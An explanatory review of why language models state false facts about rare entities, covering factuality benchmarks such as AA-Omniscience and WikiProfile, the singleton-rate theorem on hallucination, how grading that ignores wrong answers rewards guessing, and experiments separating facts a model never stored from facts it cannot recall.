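When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but declined to answer more often, and it had the highest index score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models had an index score above zero.

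By September 2026, the highest accuracy on the first version had risen to 67.2%, achieved by Claude Fable 5.1 with a hallucination rate of 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. The newer model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so the two had the same index. Artificial Analysis reported a similar index of 44 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

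Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions and drops some that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 still has the highest accuracy. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores using the definitions above, then rounded.

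| Share of all questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly correct | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |

Carbon gives about 9 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.1, but also about 17 fewer wrong ones. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about one in four of Fable 5.1's answers is wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Carbon's. Someone who can check the answers might prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon would be safer otherwise.

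Gemini 4 Argon is even more cautious, with a hallucination rate of 4%. Its index is not among the top three, so its accuracy can be no higher than about 48%. A model can therefore have a very low hallucination rate and still lack a lot of knowledge.

By November, newer models led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average of nine tests. Claude Fable 5.2 (max) had the highest score, 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). GPT-6.2 Astra was second, and Gemini 4 Neon was third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

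Those rankings are a poor guide to how often a model makes up facts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a weighting in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and the hallucination rate for 5%. Even the difference between Fable 5.1's hallucination rate and Carbon's changes the total by only about three points.

### Hard questions and rare entities

AA-Omniscience provides only indirect evidence about rare entities, because its questions are chosen for difficulty and the results are not split by popularity. Jackson and colleagues used software to write questions that only an expert should be able to answer, then tried them on many models to make sure they were hard enough. These questions can be about obscure details of well-known subjects. For example, one asks which type of error JavaScript produces when a program tries to delete a particular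 kind of property.

A model with 68% accuracy on this test could do much better on ordinary questions about famous people and much worse on questions about small rivers. The large rise in accuracy since 2025 suggests that models now hold more uncommon facts, but it does not show whether the gap between well-known and rare entities has narrowed.

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 questions, which were hard enough that GPT-4o and the Claude models of the time got fewer than half right. Some of the reference answers were wrong, and the selection of questions was unbalanced. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) therefore offers a corrected set of 1,000 questions, which models answer without tools, and better instructions for the model that grades the answers.

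The smaller set gives less precise scores, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, but its answer key is more reliable. This is a reasonable tradeoff, because adding questions reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes in the answer key.

*FACTS Parametric* shows even more clearly that questions can be difficult without being about rare entities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the test's questions reflect the interests of many users and that Wikipedia supports every answer. The researchers then kept the questions that were still difficult for models. A low score would show that a model has trouble with facts that many people want to know, which is a different problem from not knowing about an obscure cartoonist.

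### Facts on which sources disagree

Most short-question tests accept one answer as correct, but sources sometimes disagree. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recall both versions of a fact. They looked for pairs of contradictory web pages among those that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. Software and human reviewers then checked that independent, authoritative sources supported both versions, which left 1,094 questions.

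The researchers tested 32 models, all older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows how often five of the models gave both versions, gave only one, or failed. An answer failed if it contained neither version or included anything incorrect.

| Model | Both | One | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
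| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The best models nearly always recalled at least one version, but gave both only about half the time. Pan and colleagues compared the results with the number of web pages supporting each version. Models failed less often when more pages supported the more common version, and gave complete answers more often when more pages supported the less common one. These are correlations, and the pages may differ from each model's training data. The results fit Kandpal and colleagues' finding that the frequency of a particular fact matters, not just the fame of the entity.

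The high success rates do not mean that models now know most facts about rare entities. Pan and colleagues define rarity by the kind of web page, so even someone as famous as Mother Teresa, their own example, can be included. The requirement for two authoritative sources also excludes facts recorded on only one obscure page.

Giving only one version is not always a fault. In the Mother Teresa example, the two birth dates are 26 and 27 August 1910. She was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th, so a model that gives only the first date is right about her birth but does not get full credit. Some models also left out a version when they had more time to reason, because they treated the other as the consensus. A model may therefore leave out a version that it could have supplied.

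### From one answer to a paragraph

Short answers are much easier to score than descriptions. When Sun and colleagues checked 840 answers by hand, they agreed with the automatic grader 98% of the time. Each tier of Head-to-Tail has about 6,000 questions, so the margin of error on GPT-4's accuracy in a tier is about one percentage point, far too small for chance to explain a drop from 40% to 19%.

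But accuracy on single questions does not show how errors are spread across paragraphs, because models with the same score can spread them differently. Suppose a model writes paragraphs of ten facts, and each fact has a 90% chance of being right. Each paragraph will contain one error on average. If the errors are independent, about 65% of paragraphs will contain at least one, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. If the errors always occur together, only 10% of paragraphs will contain any, but every fact in those paragraphs will be wrong.

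Real descriptions probably fall in between. For example, GPT-5.4 made two errors about the Donald L. Conner House that were consistent with each other. A short question about the architect would have revealed one error but not its connection to the other.

A model writing a description can also choose which facts to include. It can leave out an uncertain date, which could make the description more accurate than its answers to a fixed list of questions. But questions often contain useful information. "Who directed this film?" indicates that the name belongs to a film and that the answer is a person. A request to describe the same title doesn't include this information, so the model may describe a novel instead, with an author, a publisher and a plot.

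*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* leaves open whether progress on short answers carries over to longer texts.

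## Statistical theory of why facts seen once are guessed

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the four researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, none in autumn, when his birthday falls. Low accuracy on rare facts does not explain why the model guessed, because it could have declined to answer.

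The researchers' explanation has two parts. Learning to predict text leads a model to make plausible guesses, and the tests developers rely on then reward it for guessing. The first part extends a theorem that Kalai and Vempala proved for a simpler case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the whole argument and added an experiment on grading.

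### Arbitrary facts and Turing's estimate

The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from patterns in its training text. A birthday is the standard example, since nothing else about a person determines it. Kalai and Vempala contrast such facts with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523. A model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can get this right without having seen that pair.

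In the formal definition, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from equally likely candidates and independently of the answers to other questions. A model that has never seen a person's birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Abstaining also counts as a valid reply.

Predicting how often a model will have to guess requires knowing how much the training text leaves out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the text itself, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The method divides the number of singletons, or facts that appear exactly once, by the total number of examples. The result, called the singleton rate, estimates the probability that the next example will be about something new.

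Suppose someone shuffles all the examples and turns over the last one. It differs from all the others only if it is a singleton, so the chance of that is exactly the singleton rate. One more example from the same source should be about as likely to be new.

Suppose ten examples state birthdays, six of them Einstein's, two Marie Curie's and one each for two obscure people. Two of the ten examples are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once. These two percentages can differ greatly in real text. In Gottesman and colleagues' counts, 23% of the linked entities in English Wikipedia have exactly one link, but those links are less than 1% of all links. Singletons should be more common among individual facts than among entities, because an article can mention a person many times and give the birthday once.

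The theorem uses facts seen once to estimate how common unseen facts are. It does not imply that a model will get the facts seen once wrong, and a model with a perfect memory would get them all right.

### The lower bound

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the share of the model's replies that are false, if questions come up as often as they do in the training text;
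- sr is the singleton rate, leaving out examples in which the reply is an abstention;
- |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and min|E| is the smallest such number for any question;
- N is the number of training examples, and ln N is its natural logarithm;
- δ is the calibration gap.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, which concerns the replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/min|E| (1/364 for birthdays). The gap δ is the difference between how often the model produces these replies and how often they occur in its training text.

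Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if a model produced those replies too often, slightly lowering all their probabilities would improve its predictions. A small δ does not require knowledge, though, since a model that gave every possible reply the same probability would have a δ of zero.

The proof uses the model to classify statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen false ones. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E|. The key step, given in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is that if the training text never answers a question, nothing in the model depends on the right answer, so that answer could be drawn at random after training. The model's classifications on such questions are therefore no better than chance.

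If 20% of the questions are of this kind, the model misjudges at least about 10% of the list. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's rate of false replies is at least about twice its rate of misjudgements, so at least about 20% of its replies are false. Misjudgements lead to false replies because, roughly, a model that rejects a true answer has to put that probability on other replies, and a model that accepts false answers will sometimes produce them.

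### Birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%

Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, and conclude that a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula gives a lower minimum. One correction, 2/min|E|, is about 0.5%, because there are 364 wrong dates for each person. The other depends on N, which here counts statements of birthdays rather than everything in the training text. The table assumes that δ is zero.

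| Training examples | (35 + 6 ln N) / √N | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

With 100,000 examples, the corrections exceed 20%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million, and any calibration gap lowers these figures. "At least 20%" is therefore a good summary only for very large collections.

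The theorem also gives an upper bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% with a hundred million examples. The lower bound is therefore nearly as high as it could be when the number of examples is large.

The theorem gives a weaker bound when questions have few possible answers. If a question has only one wrong answer, 2/min|E| equals 2 and the theorem guarantees nothing, however many examples there are.

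### Why abstaining breaks calibration

The model behind the upper bound repeats every answer in its training text and guesses at random otherwise. A second model has the same memory but abstains when the training text does not contain the answer. If the training text answers every birthday question it contains, and 20% of future questions are about people it does not cover, the first model guesses on that 20% and the second abstains.

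| | Guesses | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it has seen (80%) | right | right |
| Questions it has not seen (20%) | a random date | "I don't know" |
| Calibration gap δ | 0 | 20% |
| Error rate | 19.9% | 0 |

The cautious model never makes a mistake. This is consistent with the theorem because the model's calibration gap cancels the singleton rate. The model counts as miscalibrated only because it outputs "I don't know" much more often than the training text does. The guessing model imitates that text better, because a date follows every such question there.

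That is why the theorem applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. Developers can choose to make a model imitate its training text less closely so that it makes fewer false statements. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, despite the word "must" in their title. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the later work, says that models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a database of answers and a calculator that replies "I don't know" to everything else.

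There is some evidence of this trade-off in practice. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on such a test differs from calibration in their theorem.

### An experimental check

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. ("Monofact" is another word for singleton.) They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training example listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, taken from IMDb. They trained each model on 10,000 examples and had it generate 10,000 more.

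As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the increase that the singleton rate alone would suggest, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. The result supports the predicted direction more than any exact figure. Some of the errors may also come from the bigram model's crude design, which makes it easy to attach one film's year to another film's cast.

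Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to a small part of the training data. In some cases, extra weight on 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the share of false statements that bigram models produced.

They repeated the test with four older language models, two T5 and two GPT-2. The training data was 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. In one run with the smallest T5 model, the singleton rate was about 28%. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training reduced false statements by about 40%.

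With GPT-2, the same step at the end of training increased false statements. Extra weight at the start of training reduced them by only 8% to 10%. Most current chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2, so this smaller reduction is probably the better guide to them, though neither figure may apply.

The 40% reduction is also weak evidence of how accurately a model describes a particular rare person. Miao and Kearns measured false statements in biographies that a model generated freely, and a model can make fewer of them by writing more often about the people it knows best. The extra weighting made the T5 model more selective in this way without teaching it more about anyone. When they gave the model a name and asked for a detail such as the birthday, its error rate was about the same as before the extra weighting, whereas with ordinary training it kept falling slowly.

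### How grading rewards a guess

Developers train base models further, often to reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday then scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing, so always guessing gives a model its highest expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined in 2025 used this kind of grading.

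A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right, gains one point if it is and loses L points if it is not. Its expected score is p − (1 − p)L, compared with zero for abstaining. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set L = t / (1 − t). Answering then beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives

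p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The left side simplifies to p − t, so the model should answer only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, the same as in AA-Omniscience's index. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), and 90% requires 9.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the penalty for a wrong answer. They tested this with four models from 2025 on SimpleQA questions. The table gives the average score per question when a wrong answer loses one point.

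| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when given the rule, but they were still much too confident. With penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The same experiment shows how a test can discourage caution. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. When the question did not state a scoring rule, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 with one point deducted for each wrong answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a change that is worth adopting when errors are penalized.

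This is good evidence of what the tests reward, but weaker evidence that the tests cause models to guess. Other training choices must also matter a great deal, because the leading developers all face much the same benchmarks, yet Gemini 4 Carbon gives far fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience than Claude Fable 5.1.

### Facts that a model can partly infer

The theorem assumes that every candidate answer is equally likely, which is untrue of many facts about rare entities. A model can probably guess Doğan Güzel's nationality from his name, but the name gives no clue to his birthday. The theorem applies well to exact dates and poorly to nationalities, although the same description may contain both.

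The theorem also assumes that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that errors are more common when there are several ways, and when users' questions differ from those in the training text.

Two replies from 2026 examine what happens without the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, separate the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from the claim about how often it does. Kalai and Vempala's more general bound disappears once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of statements it leaves out. Kalai and Vempala's conclusion that the hallucination rate roughly matches the probability of meeting something new also requires unseen facts to be about equally probable.

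Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumptions, a model can say almost nothing that is both new and true. They add a group of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If the statements a model picks from this group have a 50% chance of being true, it produces one true statement for every false one. At 90%, it produces nine true statements for every false one. When it guesses a birthday at random, it produces one true statement for every 364 false ones.

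To test this, they trained gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B to propose chemical formulas with given properties, while varying how many combinations of elements appeared only once in the training data (singletons). More singletons led to more correct proposals for materials that entered the database after the models' training data ended. In a separate test of gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, more singletons increased both correct and incorrect proposals. When they repeated the training data three or five times, calibration got worse and extra singletons no longer helped.

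In this experiment, a singleton is a combination of elements, which may have several known compounds, so the results do not directly test the theorem about individual facts. However, they suggest that the same tendency to go beyond the training data can produce both good inferences and false statements. To a reader, a correct guess about Güzel's nationality would look the same as a wrong guess about his birthday.

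### Errors that the singleton rate does not predict

The theorem gives a minimum error rate, and real models can do much worse. Book and article references should have a low singleton rate, because authors and publishers repeat them on websites, in CVs and in other publications. Yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store the same information less reliably than a database.

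Kandpal and colleagues' results support this. When the training data contained about ten documents relevant to a question, the largest BLOOM model answered correctly only 25% of the time. On average, about three of those ten would have contained the answer, so a model with a perfect memory should have done much better. For rare entities, facts that a model has seen a few times but failed to learn may matter as much as facts it has never seen.

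A model can also fail to use a fact it has learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both people and a single fact that ruled out one of them, and the model had to choose between the two names. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

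The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist in 699 cases, and in 61% of these it answered both separate questions correctly. At every model setting, both separate answers were wrong in at most 5.5% of the errors. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

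Hu and colleagues theorize that the errors occur because a common association, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, can outweigh a less common fact that the question depends on. However, fame alone does not predict the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. Fame was measured mainly by page views and the length of the Wikipedia article. The researchers suspect that associations with particular awards, institutions or fields lead to the errors, but they could not count these associations in the models' training text.

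Their study does not cover statements that a model invents because it lacks knowledge, which are the subject of Kalai and colleagues' theorem, so the two explanations are compatible. Either cause could produce a wrong statement about a rare entity, but the singleton rate accounts only for errors from missing knowledge.

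## Experiments that separate missing facts from facts the model cannot reach

A model can get a rare fact wrong because it never stored the fact in its parameters, or because it stored the fact but an ordinary question fails to bring it out. Researchers call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of recall. Encoding failures call for more training text or a larger model, while better training or more computation per answer might fix recall failures. An accuracy score cannot separate the two, since the answer is wrong either way.

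Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They conclude that leading models have stored nearly all the facts in the benchmark, including those from little-read pages, and that recall is now the main problem. The evidence is fairly good for facts on Wikipedia, but the benchmark's design probably exaggerates the recall problem.

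### How WikiProfile tests a fact

Calderon and colleagues' benchmark contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each. Their running example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester.

Two tasks test whether the model has encoded a fact. In both, the model receives the original passage, cut off just before the answer. It then either continues the text or answers a question about what comes next. In the example, the passage would stop just before "Boardwalk". The training text looked much like this, so a model that stored the fact should be able to finish the sentence.

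Another four questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the club in different wordings, such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?", and two give the club and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. A model passes a question if it gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and as knowing the fact only if it passes all four recall questions.

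Suppose a model finishes the Oasis passage correctly seven times out of eight. It names the club six times out of eight in both wordings, but names the band only three times out of eight when the question is reversed. The fact counts as encoded but not known. The researchers then let the model write out its reasoning before answering. If it now passes all four questions, the fact counts as "recall with thinking", and if not, as a "recall failure".

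The table gives all five possible profiles and the share of facts in each for three of the 13 models tested.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemma 3, 27B | Gemma 3, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | 72.2% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with reasoning | 14.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
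| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

### Model size and storage

Google's Gemma 3 models have 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Encoding failures fall from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more facts but does not necessarily get better at recalling those it has stored.

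That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own figures. The smallest model has few recall failures because it encodes few facts in the first place. The last column below, calculated from the published results, counts only the facts that each model encodes.

| Model | Facts encoded | Encoded facts recalled without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 14% | 6% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 43% | 24% |
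| Gemma 3, 12B | 64% | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 76% | 47% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98% | 74% |

Within the Gemma family, larger models store more facts and recall a larger share of those they store. The improvement in recall may be greater than it looks, because the few facts that the smallest model encodes are probably among the easiest to recall.

### Popular and rare pages

These are Gemini-3-Pro's results for the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of pages, with the last two rows calculated from the others.

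| Gemini-3-Pro | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Added by reasoning, in percentage points | 11.3 | 20.1 |
| All facts recalled without reasoning | 84% | 60% |
| All facts recalled with reasoning | 95% | 79% |

Without reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro fails on about 40 of every 100 facts from rare pages. It has encoded all but five or six of those 40, so raising the encoding rate for rare pages to 99.5% would narrow the overall gap only from 24 percentage points to 21.

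In ten of the 13 models, the gap between popular and rare pages was much larger for recall than for encoding. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had not stored many of the rare facts. The much older models that Kandpal and colleagues tested did badly on facts with few relevant documents. They may also have failed to store many of those facts, but a test that counts only right and wrong answers cannot confirm this.

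Reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. It narrowed Gemini-3-Pro's recall gap between popular and rare pages from about 21 points to 12.5. It did not narrow the gap for the Gemma models or GPT-4.1-mini, which were not specifically trained to reason and were only told to think step by step.

### How far the test itself could explain the results

The 94.5% figure applies to rare facts drawn from Wikipedia, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have stored. WikiProfile probably contains few facts that appear only once in the training text, so encoding failures could be far more common for entities with no Wikipedia page.

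The passage might also help a model work out an answer it never stored. Half of the passages are at least 100 words long, and one about a Manchester band narrows down the clubs where the band could have played first. The researchers tried to remove facts that were easy to guess, and their instructions reject "South Africa" as the missing words in a sentence about a Johannesburg airline. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts with the same passages, so the answers cannot be obvious, but a stronger model can make better use of clues. Testing a model on passages about events after its training would show how often it can guess correctly.

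The scoring rules may distort the comparison more. A model needs to pass only one of two questions to encode a fact, but all four to know it. Suppose it had a 96% chance of passing any question about a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one, with or without the passage. If the results were independent, the scores would be:

- encoding: 1 − 0.04² = 99.8% for popular facts and 1 − 0.11² = 98.8% for rare ones;
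- recall: 0.96⁴ = 85% for popular facts and 0.89⁴ = 63% for rare ones.

The recall figures are almost the same as Gemini-3-Pro's, even though this imaginary model has no particular difficulty with recall. A difference of 7 points on each question becomes 1 point in encoding and 22 in recall. The actual distortion must be smaller, because real results are not independent: a model that fails one wording of a question will often fail the other. A fairer comparison would use the same number of questions and the same rule for passing for both encoding and recall.

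Reverse questions make the recall test harder still. GPT-5 recalls about 65% of the facts it encodes when all four questions count, but 82.9% when only the two direct ones do. About half of its recall failures are therefore facts it gets right when asked directly. A request to describe Oasis supplies the band's name and calls for facts such as the club, so the direct questions better indicate how well a model can describe an entity.

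These problems make the size of the recall gap uncertain, but they do not explain all of the results. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. We would expect this difference if reasoning helps models recall stored facts, but the encoded facts may also have been easier, which would account for some of it.

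### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Naming a club requires no working out, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help a model do it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off and 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions.

One explanation is that extra text gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of the text's content. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. The table shows how often a single answer was correct.

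| Gemini-2.5-Flash | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler phrase | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The meaningless filler produced most of the improvement. In one case, the model with no reasoning gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the correct year, 2018, with long filler, but was wrong again with a single copy of the filler phrase. Performance on SimpleQA Verified declined once the filler grew beyond about 2,000 tokens.

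The content of the reasoning also matters, especially for whether a model can find the right answer at least once in many attempts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and correctly ended with Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then switched reasoning off and supplied the list without the tenth king, and the model still answered correctly. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. They call this effect factual priming, meaning that related facts make the missing one easier to recall.

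Priming can also backfire, because the model may invent the related facts. The researchers used a checker with web search to look for false statements in the reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably account for much of that difference, since they lead to both false reasoning and wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question, attempts with false statements in their reasoning were still correct less often, but the gap was much smaller. For an obscure person, a model may have few true related facts to draw on, so its reasoning could add plausible detail without leading to the right answer.

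Models also do not always reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and found that explicitly telling them to think step by step could still improve their recall. They also found that further training could improve models' access to their parametric knowledge.

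### Training a model to recall more

Some training can improve recall even without reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times and training makes rewarded answers more probable. Correct answers earned 1 point and incorrect ones earned nothing. The researchers removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the model could not learn the test answers during training.

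The table gives accuracy before training, after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, and after reinforcement learning, in that order.

| Model | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 / 29.5 / 46.4 | 23.5 / 29.5 / 31.4 | 5.4 / 5.4 / 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8 / 25.4 / 36.9 | 21.1 / 25.7 / 27.5 | 3.6 / 3.9 / 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 / 23.7 / 34.1 | 17.0 / 22.1 / 22.3 | 4.2 / 4.0 / 3.9 |

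To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from the models before reinforcement learning. Among questions a model had originally got wrong, reinforcement learning fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct answers in the sample, and about 84% of those with at least 65. It even fixed 6% to 13% of those with no correct answer in the sample.

After training, the models were about as likely to answer a question from Natural Questions correctly in one or two attempts as they had been in 16 or 32 attempts before. With 256 attempts, they did almost as well before training as after. The models could therefore already produce most of the answers before training, but only very rarely, and training made them do so reliably.

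The most useful training questions were those the model never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the improvement gained from training on all the data. During training, the model eventually produced a correct answer to some of these questions, and the reward then made it more likely to give that answer again.

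This is good evidence that a wrong answer does not prove a fact is missing, but the results are weaker for rare entities. On PopQA, the dataset here that was built around popularity, ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and nearly all of it for Qwen. Some of that improvement may come from better guesses at PopQA's more predictable answers, such as colours and countries. On SimpleQA, where the models initially answered only about 4% or 5% of questions correctly, there was no consistent benefit from reinforcement learning, which depends on occasional correct answers that may never occur for the rarest facts.

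This training, like most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, penalizes a wrong answer no more than an abstention. It could therefore also encourage the model to guess at facts it never stored.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Training after pretraining can also damage recall. Researchers had long suspected that teaching a model unfamiliar facts at this stage encourages hallucination, and Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is now obsolete. They first sorted questions by how reliably the model answered them:

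- it always gave the right answer when choosing the most probable tokens, as with the founder of Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes);
- it sometimes did, as with the capital of Toledo District (Punta Gorda);
- it gave the right answer only when they added randomness, as with Scott McGrew's occupation (journalist);
- it never gave the right answer, as with the location of Benedict (Hubbard County).

They treated facts in the last group as unknown and the rest as known, then fine-tuned the model on various mixtures. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it did learn them, it began to get other questions wrong, following this approximate rule:

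test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known training examples the model has learned, divided by the total number of examples, and U is the same ratio for unknown examples. If half of the examples are known and the model has learned only those, its predicted accuracy is about 40.6%. If it then learns the unknown half as well, the prediction falls to 36.4%.

The damage was greatest in a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts. Of the questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning, it still got 95.6% right when the researchers stopped training early, but only 55.8% when they continued until it had learned all the training examples. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unknown examples.

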